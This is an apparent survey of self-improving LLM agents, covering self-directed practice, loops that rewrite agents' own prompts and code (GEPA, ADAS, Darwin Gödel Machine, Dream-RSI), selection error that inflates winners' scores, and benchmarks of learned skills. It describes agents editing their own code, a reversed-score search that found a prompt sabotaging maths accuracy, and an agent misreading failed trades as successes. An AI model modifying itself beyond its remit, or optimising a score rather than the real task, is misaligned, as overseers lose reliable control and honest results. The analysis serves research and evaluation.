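An agent that marks its own work will store more mistakes if it practises at the edge of its ability than if it practises what it mostly knows. Colas and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's verdicts with human ones on 100 of LMA3's episodes. GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 9% of the failures and wrongly rejected 9% of the successes. The agent succeeded in 56% of these episodes, so about 7% of the accepted results were wrong. If it chose harder tasks and succeeded only 20% of the time, the same error rates would make 28% of the accepted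 results wrong.

An agent can avoid much of this by choosing tasks whose results something other than itself can check. GenericAgent, for example, is supposed to store only what successful tool use has confirmed. But code can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. Limiting practice to tasks with an outside check also excludes much of what users want, such as a well-written explanation for an unusual expense.

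Even an agent with good judgement on all these points could practise the wrong things. LMA3's goals included wasting food and packing potatoes into the dishwasher. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports on 18 runs in which agents had no task. Each model showed its own patterns of behaviour, and no agent asked for more capabilities. What an agent does without a task may therefore depend more on its base model than on its users' needs.

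Users can correct this by setting the aim or commenting on the agent's choices. Nachkov's agent chose newer tasks when a person asked for them, but the effect soon wore off because the agent did not store the request. Records of actual use are more dependable than a model's guess about which tasks are useful, but they mostly show common tasks and include few of the rare ones where a mistake would be serious. For example, the expense agent might practise taxi receipts every night but never a change of bank account.

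The replies to all four objections depend on something outside the model's own judgement, such as a log of failures, an environment that checks results, or a person who sets the aim. Self-directed practice is plausible with that support, but there is little evidence that an agent can manage without it.

### "Practise whatever you are bad at"

Suppose an employee tells the expense agent to "practise whatever you are bad at" and leaves it running. If the test is who chooses the tasks, this is still self-driven evolution, because the employee has set only the aim and the agent has to decide whether to work on currencies, missing receipts or hotel bills.

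A stricter definition that also required the agent to choose its aim would exclude Voyager, GenericAgent and probably every other working system. Nachkov and colleagues point out that an agent's goals always depend on its design and instructions, even when these are very vague.

Small changes to the instruction change the answer. "Practise claims in Swiss francs until they go through" assigns the task, so the agent is only using trial and error and storing the results. "Work through these 50 old claims in whatever order helps you most" is a borderline case, like the experiment with the selection program, because the agent chooses the order but not the claims.

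The instruction also relies heavily on the agent's record of its failures. If the accounting program rejected 12 claims for missing receipts last month, the agent can find them in its log and practise those. But if the program accepted a claim dated 07/10/2026 and read 7 October as 10 July, the log records a success, so the agent will spend the weekend practising receipts and not dates.

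## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

An agent adds to its notes and skills through practice, but its standing instructions and harness code usually stay as a developer wrote them. An agent can revise those too. The expense agent could rewrite its instructions for reading a receipt, or add a function to its own code to compare the preview with the ticket.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system helps to modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system both for its tasks and for further improvement. This is appealing because one improvement may make the next easier to find. Claims of recursive self-improvement have become common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence for these claims, lists at least 14 papers from September 2026 alone.

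### The common algorithm

Many of these systems run the same loop:

1. Keep a pool of versions, which at first contains only the original.
2. Choose one version as the parent.
3. Have a model propose a change to the parent, usually after reading how the parent did on some tasks.
4. Score the changed version on a set of tasks.
5. Add it to the pool or discard it, then return to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the system returns the version with the highest score.

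SkillOpt, which edits a skill document and keeps only edits that raise its score, works much like this loop with a pool of one. That is simple, but it can get stuck when two changes help only in combination. Suppose the expense agent moves its date handling into a separate function, which gains nothing until a later edit makes that function check the preview. A system that keeps only improvements would throw away the first edit and never reach the second. With a larger pool, it can return to a version that looked no better at the time. (Unlike SkillOpt, the method in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) also accepts ties.)

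### GEPA: prompts revised from written diagnoses

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to prompts. In step 3, a model reads the traces and scores from a few tasks, along with any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It works out which parts of the prompt helped or hurt, then writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same few tasks, the system tests it on a larger validation set.

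GEPA improved one system that answers questions about Wikipedia articles by searching twice. The original prompt for the second search did little more than name the inputs and the output. The revised prompt tells the model to search for what the first search missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. With GEPA's revised prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on these questions rose from 38.0% to 69.0%.

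GEPA sometimes chooses a parent that is worse overall but best on some tasks. Suppose the expense agent's instructions have three versions. Version A handles train, hotel and taxi claims but fails on foreign currencies, version B handles only foreign currencies, and version C handles only train and hotel claims. A system that always edits the best version would pick A every time. GEPA drops C, because A handles everything C does, and then picks A three times out of four and B one time in four, in proportion to the number of claims on which each is best. It can therefore build on whatever B got right about currencies.

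With this rule, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by 12.4 points on four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 when it always edited the best version and 5.1 when it worked from the best four. Merging prompts from two separate lines of descent was less successful. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks by about one point but lowered Qwen's by more than two.

Without merging, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on those six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%, and Qwen's from 45.2% to 54.9%. MIPROv2, an earlier program that searches for instructions and worked examples, raised the two averages to 58.7% and 47.8%. Reinforcement learning, which changed Qwen's weights, raised its average to 48.9% after 24,000 practice runs per benchmark. It did better than GEPA on competition maths, scoring 38.0% against 32.0%.

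Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs than reinforcement learning. That figure counts only the runs before the best prompt appeared. On the benchmark behind it, the best prompt appeared after 678 runs, but the search had a budget of 3,593. Counting the full budget, GEPA used nearly seven times fewer runs. A developer can't stop at run 678, because nobody knows until the search ends that no later prompt will be better. GEPA also used most of its runs to score prompts. Only 79 to 737 runs, depending on the benchmark, produced the traces and feedback that led to the best prompt.

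The loop improves whatever the score measures, even if the score rewards wrong answers. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA look for instructions that did not change or contradict the task but made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths. It found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins with the rule for formatting the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of a number.

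### ADAS: a model that designs agents

ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) applies the loop to whole agents. A "meta-agent", which itself never changes, generates a new agent, the system scores it on a benchmark, and the meta-agent uses the result to design the next one.

Scoring a complete agent is expensive. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, put the cost of ADAS at about $500 for a single agent generation on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, with only 20 sample tasks. They also argue that a score alone does not show why an agent failed. For example, software repair agents often committed their changes too early and so submitted an empty patch. An empty patch scores the same as a wrong repair, but the cause is visible in the trace. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%. ReCreate therefore gives the designing model the full traces, as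 GEPA does for prompts.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In ADAS, a better agent does not help design the next one. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had a programming agent edit its own code. Changing an agent's code is a programming task, so they assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, meaning the average value of its results. Nobody can prove this for a working agent without very restrictive assumptions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a seemingly useful tool for running tests. Whether it helps depends on how the base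 model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one project can confuse the agent in another.

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks. Unlike a proof, which holds wherever its assumptions do, a test covers only the tasks in it, and a version can pass by luck. The system also differs from Schmidhuber's design in that it keeps versions that score worse than their parents and cannot change some parts of itself, including the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

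It starts from an agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise a version's chances and having many children lowers them, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
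3. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising agents get 200 in total.
4. The agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, whatever its score.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, made the edits. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs that people had confirmed were solvable, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best verified open-source agent of the time. The agent had learned to view part of a file, to replace an exact piece of text instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose between them. Programmers had already built features like these by hand, so the result is stronger evidence that the search works than that it can invent new features. The run took about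 two weeks, and they reported "significant API costs".

The researchers also ran the system with each of its two main parts removed in turn. When the original agent made all the edits, gains came early and then tapered off quickly. When the system had no archive and always edited the latest working version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive helped in the successful run because it kept versions that scored lower than their parents. Two of these, from rounds 4 and 56, were in the line of edits that led to the best agent, and a system that required every edit to raise the score would have discarded both.

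### Dream-RSI: testing search strategies on old records

Choosing which version to edit and when to give up on it can matter as much as the edits themselves, but testing a search strategy normally requires running a whole search. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Google, reduces this work by recording every attempt in a search, with its score, and testing new strategies on that record.

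Suppose a search made 60 attempts at a program, ten on each of six designs, and only the second design kept improving. A new strategy might abandon any design after three attempts without progress. Replayed on the records of that search, it would make three attempts on each of the five poor designs and ten on the good one, reaching the same result in 25 attempts. This test only requires looking up 25 stored scores, not writing or running new programs. A model studies such replays and rewrites the strategy's code several times. The system then uses the best version for the next real search, which adds to the records.

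Replay can't show what an untried design would have achieved, or what more attempts at a tried one would have produced. The system always includes the current strategy among the candidates, so the one it chooses never does worse than the current strategy on the recorded searches, but it can do worse on the next search.

On most tasks, Zheng and colleagues compared the system with one that kept its first strategy throughout. The results were mixed:

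- **Programs for graphics chips.** On two tasks, the changing strategy produced equally fast programs with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer attempts. On two others, it produced programs that ran 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast for a similar number of attempts.
- **A statistical algorithm.** With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average running time on six held-out datasets fell from 3,587 to 2,931 milliseconds, using 317 calls to the agent instead of 550. But the new program was slower on five of the six, and one large dataset accounts for the whole improvement. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was faster on five of six.
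- **Mathematical problems.** Changing the strategy gave a slightly better result on one problem, the same result on the second and a slightly worse one on the third.

The system also improved an agent's harness, raising Claude Opus 4.8's score from 72.5% to 80.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Zheng and colleagues did not compare this result with a fixed strategy, estimating that another full search would cost more than $100,000. The experiment therefore can't show that changing the strategy caused the gain. The search also picked the winning harness by its score on the same 89 tasks, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

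### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the expense agent writes 20 versions of its instructions, but every version still has a 50% chance of filing any given claim correctly, the same as the original. A developer tests each version on 50 old claims. Most versions will get within a few claims of 25 right. But the best of the 20 will get 31.6 right on average, or about 63%, so the developer will see an improvement of 13 percentage points that is due only to chance.

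This is selection error. If every version truly succeeds with probability p and each attempts N tasks, the best score will be roughly:

p + z√(p(1 − p) / N)

The square root is how far chance typically moves a version's score, here 7.1 points. The factor z grows with the number of versions, from 1.16 for five to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table shows the best version's apparent score when every version truly solves 50%.

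| Versions tried | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 1,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% | 54% |

A longer search therefore makes the problem worse, and more tasks per version make it better but cost more. (The calculation assumes that every task is a coin toss. In practice some tasks are so easy or so hard that all versions get the same result, which leaves less room for luck.)

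Testing the winning version on held-out tasks corrects the estimate. If the developer tries it on 50 fresh claims, its expected score is 50%, because its luck on the old claims does not carry over. The score on a single test could still easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 200 fresh claims, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. Held-out tasks don't help the developer find a better version, and they give an unbiased score only if they play no part in choosing one. If the developer sees a disappointing result and switches to the runner-up, the fresh claims have been used to choose a version. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* uses its "held-out" tasks to decide which rewrites to keep, so an unbiased final score would need a third set of tasks.

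Luck can also block real progress. Suppose one version gets 32 of the 50 claims right by chance and sets the record. A later version whose true success rate is 56%, a gain of six points, has only about a 10% chance of beating 32. A system that requires each new version to beat the record will probably reject it. Retesting the record holder on other tasks would help, and keeping the runners-up in an archive also helps.

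The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, are consistent with selection error. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent and the winner on the full benchmark, the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain remained. The winner's score fell by seven points, while the original agent, which had not been selected for its score, hardly changed. The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, so the winner may have scored a little below 30.7% on the tasks it had never seen.

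Dream-RSI ran each harness twice on the 89 tasks, for a total of 178 runs each. By the same formula, if 20 harnesses were all as good as the original, the best would appear to score up to about 79% by chance. The reported score is 80.9%. The true inflation is probably smaller, since many of the tasks do not have even odds of success. Only a test on other tasks could show how much of the 8.4-point gain is real.

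### What the editing model should see

To propose a good change, a model needs a record of what the system has already tried. After dozens of attempts, the full record no longer fits in the context window. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, compared ways to handle this. Their agent spends 50 or 100 rounds either building a machine-learning program for an online competition or writing fast code for a graphics chip, and it gets a score after each round. They changed one part of the harness at a time and tested each change with three models, including GPT-6 Sol.

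The basic harness showed the model its most recent attempts in full and dropped the older ones. An alternative called "folding" replaced each attempt with a short digest that the model could open to see the full record. Folding came first in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and improved results by 8.6% on average. "Compaction", which merged the older attempts into one running summary, improved results by only 0.3%.

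Folding and compaction used about the same amount of text, so length does not explain the difference. With folding, the model's context included 42 past attempts on average, compared with about six in the basic harness. A running summary loses more detail about each attempt as the history grows, much as ACE's predecessor lost its notes when a model kept rewriting them.

The agent also wrote lessons for itself, which the paper calls skills. Having a library of these lessons improved results by 2.1%. Deleting any lesson the agent had not chosen for five rounds in a row gained another 4.1%, more than merging similar lessons (2.2%) or turning successful ones into permanent rules (3.0%). A permanent rule can stop being useful because advice that suited an early solution may not suit a later one. In one case, deletion left 31 lessons, compared with 312 in the basic harness.

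Tam and colleagues then combined folding and deletion in one system and compared it with two established systems on GPT-6 Sol, giving each 100 rounds. The combined system won medals in 16 of 22 competitions, against 13 and 14 for the other two. The agents saw their competition score after every round and the researchers counted the best one, which probably inflates all three results. The agent also started each problem with an empty library, so the study covers learning within a problem but not from one problem to the next.

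### Whether the loop still needs a fixed procedure

GEPA and SkillOpt both set rules for what the editing model reads, when it may edit and when it must stop. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) asked whether a strong model still needs these rules. They let GPT-5.5 decide when to look at evidence, run a test, rewrite the skill, return to an earlier version or stop. It did not control the goal, the budget, the permitted data or the sealed set of test tasks, which each method could use only once, at the end.

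The table shows the results when GPT-5.5 also carried out the tasks. GEPA did not have its full budget on spreadsheets, so its score there is not comparable.

| Benchmark (number of sealed tasks) | Original skill | SkillOpt | GEPA | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with search results (1,400) | 78.6% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Spreadsheets (280) | 39.6% | 76.1% | – | 76.1% |
| Office documents (172) | 58.7% | 70.3% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
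| Advanced maths (124) | 38.7% | 50.0% | 40.3% | 68.5% |

Counting the tests in which a smaller model carried out the tasks, free choice beat SkillOpt in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. It also beat GEPA in five of six. Each score comes from a single run, and several of the leads are small, such as the four-question lead over SkillOpt on office documents. The 23-question lead in advanced maths is much harder to attribute to chance.

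When GPT-5.5 had to rewrite the skill once without seeing any results, it lowered both scores on advanced maths, so it did not simply know better instructions from the start. It used a median of 34% of the task-model tokens allotted to SkillOpt, though in three of the eight settings it slightly exceeded the allotment for its own thinking.

With weaker editors, the result reversed. When Qwen3.5-27B made the edits, SkillOpt reached 58.9% on advanced maths, compared with 49.2% for free choice. The smallest model, with four billion weights, could not produce any valid actions on its own, but SkillOpt's fixed steps raised its score from 30.7% to 55.7%. Xue and Yang conclude that a fixed procedure helps models that can't plan the search themselves. The external limits are useful even with capable editors, since a sealed test protects against selection error regardless of the editor's ability.

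### Whether gains compound

An improvement compounds if it helps produce the next one. This can happen only if the loop changes part of the process that makes improvements, and most loops change very little of that process.

| System | What the loop rewrites | What stays fixed, besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts for the task | The instructions for revising prompts, the choice of parent, the scoring |
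| ADAS | Agents for the task | The meta-agent that designs them |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its editing tools | The choice of parent, the archive, the scoring |
| Dream-RSI | The search strategy | The agents that make attempts and revise the strategy, the scoring |

GEPA's later revisions start from better prompts, but the process that writes them does not improve. Dream-RSI does improve part of its own search, but in the Terminal-Bench experiment a standard agent made every attempt, even after the search had found a better harness. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine uses each new agent to write its successors. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two newer systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Ren and colleagues describe another descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which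 favors versions whose whole line of descendants is productive.

The fixed model sets a second limit. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks, its base model could solve 60% with the best possible harness, and each round of editing closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first round gains 4 points, the second gains 3.6, and after ten rounds the agent solves 46%. A better editor that closes a fifth of the gap each round reaches 46% in five rounds, but it can't get past 60% either.

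There is some evidence that the underlying model affects both how well an agent performs with the same code and how well it edits itself. When Zhang and colleagues put different models into the best agent from their SWE-bench run, the same code solved 33.0% of tasks with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one the agent had evolved with. In Xue and Yang's test on advanced maths, replacing the medium editor with GPT-5.5 raised the free-editing result by 16 points. With GPT-5.5 as the editor, free editing and SkillOpt differed by four points. An agent that can't change its weights can't get the 16-point gain by editing itself.

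The published curves mostly level off. Averaged over all the harnesses and models that Tam and colleagues compared, the competition score rose by 41.6 points in the first half of the run and 2.9 in the second, on a scale where 100 is the threshold for a gold medal. The speed of graphics-chip code rose by 65.2% in the first half and 7.4% in the second. Part of the slowdown comes from the experiment's design, because the team deliberately started from weak solutions that were easy to improve at first. The slowdown was also less severe with better record-keeping. On a harder set of chip problems, the team's combined harness still gained 11.9% in the second half, while the two older systems gained 0.8% and 5.2%.

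Curves of this kind can be misleading because many plot the best score so far, which can never fall. In the example of the 20 useless versions, the best score so far would average 50% after one version, 58% after five, 61% after ten and 63% after 20. The agent would seem to learn fast and then approach its limit, although it had not improved. Scoring the best version at each stage on held-out tasks would avoid this false impression.

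The strongest evidence that gains compound is still the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison of two systems, one with a fixed editor and one whose editor improved. Both had an archive and the same base model, and the system with the improving editor kept gaining for longer. This is consistent with compounding on a small scale, though Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. A more direct test would give the first and last agents the same program to improve and the same number of edits, then compare the results on held-out tasks. If the last agent's edits were no better, its higher score would show only that it had become better at programming.

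## Whether the gains transfer, last and can be revised

A higher score at the end of a run does not prove that an agent learned from its experience. Suppose the expense agent files 60% of claims correctly in its first week and 85% in its fifth. Its notes may have helped, but the later claims may have been easier, or an update may have made the accounting program's error messages clearer.

### Two controls

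The simplest control is an identical agent that handles the same claims in the same order but stores nothing. If that agent improves from 60% to 80%, learning can account for only five points of the learning agent's 25-point gain.

A developer can also test the learning agent with its stored state switched off. If it still files 85% of the fifth week's claims correctly, its notes did not produce the extra five points. Perhaps the developer, while installing the memory, also added an instruction to check the preview, and that instruction produced the gain.

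Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, used both controls and calculated two differences:

gain from learning = score with stored state − score of an agent that never stores anything

effect of stored state = score with it − score of the same agent with it switched off

These controls show whether stored state helped on one set of tasks at one time. A good lesson should also work on somewhat different tasks, last while the agent learns other things, and be revised when the facts change. Lin and colleagues' benchmark, EvoPathBench, tests these three properties separately.

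### A simulated trading market

EvoPathBench consists of 1,800 sequences of trading tasks in a partly simulated market. A program generates new price paths that follow statistical patterns in public records from the Binance exchange. The tasks fall into six families, including one where prices drift steadily in one direction, one where they jump suddenly, and one where trading is expensive.

Each sequence has five tasks, and in each task the agent makes three trading decisions over 24 market steps. Its score is its return minus penalties for breaking trading rules and for letting its wealth fall too far below its peak. The agent can update its stored state after every task. The researchers freeze a copy of that state before the first task and after each of the five, then test these six checkpoints on held-out tasks.

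The sequences come in three types:

- **Accumulation.** All five tasks come from one family. The tests then use new price paths ("familiar" tasks) or also change the other traders or the form in which information arrives ("shifted" tasks).
- **Interference.** Two tasks from one family precede three from other families, and the researchers test the first family before and after those three.
- **Reversal.** A relation in the market holds for three tasks and is the opposite in the last two.

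Lin and colleagues compared ten configurations on two base models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. The baseline stores nothing, and "context" rereads its recent history in full. Three others store short lessons. One adds a lesson after every task, another stores rules that a single task can establish, and the third stores rules that need support from two tasks. The other five, including SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, write skills. The table shows differences from the baseline, which appear to be in percentage points of return after penalties.

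| Configuration | Familiar tasks | Shifted tasks | Extra loss after unrelated tasks | Improvement after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.69 | 0.02 |
| Lesson after each task | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Rules from one task | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | 0.72 |
| Rules from two tasks | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | −0.21 | 0.28 |
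| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 | 0.19 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.48 | 0.23 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Context, SkillOpt, SkillX and SkillGrad all beat the baseline on familiar tasks but fell below it on shifted ones. SkillBoost, which proposes several edits and keeps the best one that passes its tests, gained the most on both, but its gain was two-thirds smaller on the shifted tasks.

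Many of the smaller differences could be chance. An agent with its skill switched off should behave like the baseline, so comparing with either one should give nearly the same result. With familiar and shifted tasks weighted equally, SkillOpt gained 0.25 points over the baseline but lost 0.03 points compared with itself without the skill. The gap of almost 0.3 points between these results is as large as several of the differences in the table.

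Individual sequences can also differ widely from the average. SkillBoost helped with shifted tasks on average, but one of its skill documents reliably did harm on a shifted task. Lin and colleagues ran that document 50 times on the same two tests. It beat the baseline in 43 runs on the familiar task and lost to it in 48 runs on the shifted one.

The order of the tasks also affected the gains. When the same five tasks were given in three different orders, SkillOpt's gains were 5.6, −3.9 and 0.9 points, and SkillBoost's were −0.2, 5.9 and 0.6. The test was small, with only ten chances to update per order, but the differences are far larger than any in the table. In a benchmark that used a single order, either method could have ranked first.

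### Forgetting

In the interference sequences, the baseline scored lower on the second test than on the first in 23.6% of cases. The baseline stores nothing, so these drops were chance variation, which a researcher without a baseline would have mistaken for forgetting.

The learning configurations' scores fell in 11% to 24% of sequences, and all except SkillOpt lost less on average than the baseline. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often than the baseline's, but its average drop was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. In the worst tenth of sequences, SkillOpt lost an average of 12.7 points and the baseline lost 7.5.

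A company with fifty expense agents, for example, would want to know if five of them had lost the ability to file a hotel claim, even if the agents' average performance had improved.

Low forgetting can also mean that a method learned little that it could lose. SkillX forgot very little, but it had gained little on familiar tasks and nothing on shifted ones.

### Revising a rule that has changed

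Lin and colleagues measured revision by testing each agent under the new relation before it had seen any evidence of the change, after one contrary task, and after two. They then subtracted the baseline's change in score from each agent's. No method's improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Progress between the checkpoints was also uneven. SkillOpt went from 0.03 points above the baseline to 0.56 below it after one contrary task, then to 0.44 above it after two. SkillBoost went from 0.28 below to 0.38 above, then returned to the baseline. Rules from a single task improved most, but they started 0.63 points below the baseline and finished only 0.09 above it. A large improvement can therefore mean only that the agent dropped a harmful rule it had learned.

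This is weak evidence that the methods cannot revise rules, because two contrary tasks give them little to learn from. In a noisy market, a sensible trader might also wait for more evidence before abandoning a rule that had worked three times.

### What acceptance tests catch and miss

To see how well acceptance tests work, the researchers ran a generic program for updating skills with and without strict tests. The strict version saved an edit only if it raised the average score on a set of internal test tasks without lowering the scores on too many of them. The researchers then tried every proposed edit, including the rejected ones, on tasks that hadn't been used to accept or reject edits.

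| | Open acceptance | Strict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between internal tests and unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

Strict tests halved the harmful updates, mainly by accepting far fewer updates of any kind. They were no better at predicting which edits would help on unseen tasks, as the last row shows. They still raised scores in this experiment, by 0.37 points on familiar tasks and 1.42 on shifted ones, so the harm they prevented outweighed the improvements they missed.

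Proposing four candidate edits instead of one was less successful. The best candidate was better, but the program often failed to choose it, and scores on shifted tasks fell by 1.46 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that choosing between edits is now a bigger problem than generating them.

Acceptance tests have particular trouble when a rule changes, as one of SkillBoost's decisions shows. The agent had completed three tasks under the old relation and one under the new one. Edit B gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost an average of 2.9 on the old ones. Edit C gained 5.3 on the old tasks but lost 8.9 on the new one. SkillBoost rejected both because it rejects any edit that makes a quarter or more of the test tasks worse, and with four tasks a single loss is enough. If it had kept the edit with the best average, it would have chosen C, which suited the old market relation that no longer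 held.

Testing on old tasks prevents an agent from losing abilities it still needs. But when a change makes a rule outdated, the same tests still favour that rule. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether a worse result on an old task means the agent has lost a needed ability or made a necessary correction.

### The cost in tokens

In the main experiment, SkillBoost had the largest overall gain, 0.80 points, but used 120.7 million tokens. SkillOpt gained 0.55 points with 70.2 million, and the baseline used 33.9 million. For each million tokens beyond the baseline, SkillOpt gained about 0.015 points and SkillBoost about 0.009.

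SkillOpt used 36.3 million extra tokens, of which only 2.8 million went to writing edits. The rest went to testing edits and running the agent with a skill in its prompt. Acceptance testing is therefore one of the more token-intensive parts of learning, which is a reason to make the tests informative.

Using more tokens did not reliably improve scores. The configuration that reread the full recent history used 141.6 million tokens, more than any other, but scored slightly below the baseline overall. The three configurations with short lessons each added less than three million tokens and also scored below the baseline.

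These figures probably understate how worthwhile learning can be in regular use. Each sequence ended after five tasks, whereas a company could spread the cost of producing one good skill over thousands of claims.

### How far a trading simulation generalises

Lin and colleagues chose trading because they could change the rules at will, repeat the same price path and score every decision. The three types of sequence do not depend on finance, so researchers could build them for other work. No one knows whether the results would be similar, and Lin and colleagues call tests outside trading a critical next step.

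Market feedback is unusually misleading because a bad decision can make money. In one published sequence, the agent that rereads its history tried to sell shares in all five tasks, but none of its orders went through. It made a profit each time because it still held the shares while their price rose. By the third task, it was citing "prior successful trims" as a reason to sell. On the same tasks, SkillGrad wrote a skill for checking whether each order had gone through.

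The expense agent should learn and revise its rules more easily than these traders did, because an accounting program that rejects a date gives much clearer feedback. An agent that writes advertisements or handles complaints is more like the traders, since it may not find out for weeks whether its choices worked, and other things also affect the result.

### What other benchmarks found

Other benchmarks compare agents with and without stored state on more ordinary work. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants over a series of separate sessions. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran five learning methods on tasks from six existing benchmarks, including software repair, web research and customer service. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten kinds of memory, using models that are now old. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen,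 Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long series of office, programming and research tasks, some of which build on earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Feedback to the agent | Effect of stored state, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| PAST-Bench | Facts, procedures and corrections in earlier sessions | +13 to +24, depending on the model (Hermes agent) |
| AgentStream | Only its own judgement and the results of its actions | +0.8 to +1.4 on average |
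| Evo-Memory | Whether each answer was right | −6 to +5, depending on the memory (single questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| EvoLink-Bench | Comments and a score after each attempt | Facts and rules: +5 to +36. Practical tasks: −0.4 to +8.5 (GPT-6.1 Terra, without updates between tasks) |

The large gains in PAST-Bench and the small ones in AgentStream are compatible. Xue and colleagues clear the agent's context between sessions and leave the decisive rule out of later tasks, so an agent without stored state often has to guess. In AgentStream, an agent could solve each task without having seen the others, and its notes could contribute only general strategies. The SkillsBench results are consistent with this, since human-written skills seemed to help most where the model lacked information.

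EvoLink-Bench found a similar contrast within one study. Keeping earlier files and context raised all five agents' scores on tasks that depended on facts and rules, but made almost no difference to three of them on practical tasks such as programming and data analysis. In PAST-Bench, too, stored state added 23 to 37 points on tasks that needed a remembered fact but only 3 to 19 on tasks that needed a procedure.

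Learning agents in AgentStream improve on the baseline on average, but they beat it in only two-thirds of 135 comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 usually benefited, while GPT-5.4 did worse than its baseline in 11 of 15 combinations of method and task order. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model collects too many failures to learn anything useful from them. This is plausible, but AgentStream reports no spread for the baseline scores, which seem to come from one run per model. A lucky baseline run would make all 15 combinations for that model look worse.

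Yan and colleagues also varied how the tasks arrived. ACE, which puts its notes directly into the prompt, gained 2.3 points when it kept separate notes for each benchmark and lost 1.3 when tasks from all six benchmarks arrived in a random mixture. The three methods that retrieve only relevant notes did best in the mixture. They conclude that notes about other kinds of work distract the agent. But irrelevant notes are not the whole explanation, because ACE still gained 2.3 points when it worked through the benchmarks one after another with a single set of notes, which also left notes about other work in its prompt.

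In Evo-Memory, more elaborate memory methods did not always work best. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a simple method that retrieved similar past tasks raised the average score from 54% to 59%, while four of the 13 methods compared with the baseline scored below the baseline. The agents learned after each task whether they had been right. Few agents get such reliable feedback in normal use.

EvoLink-Bench also shows how easy it is to mistake chance for learning. Chen and colleagues ran each agent in two conditions, one that kept its stored state unchanged and one that allowed updates after each task. One agent, DeepSeek Harness, could not make such updates, yet it scored 7.7 points higher on practical tasks in the condition that allowed them. Only chance or software changes between runs could have caused this difference, so updates may have had no effect in other agents that showed a similar gain.

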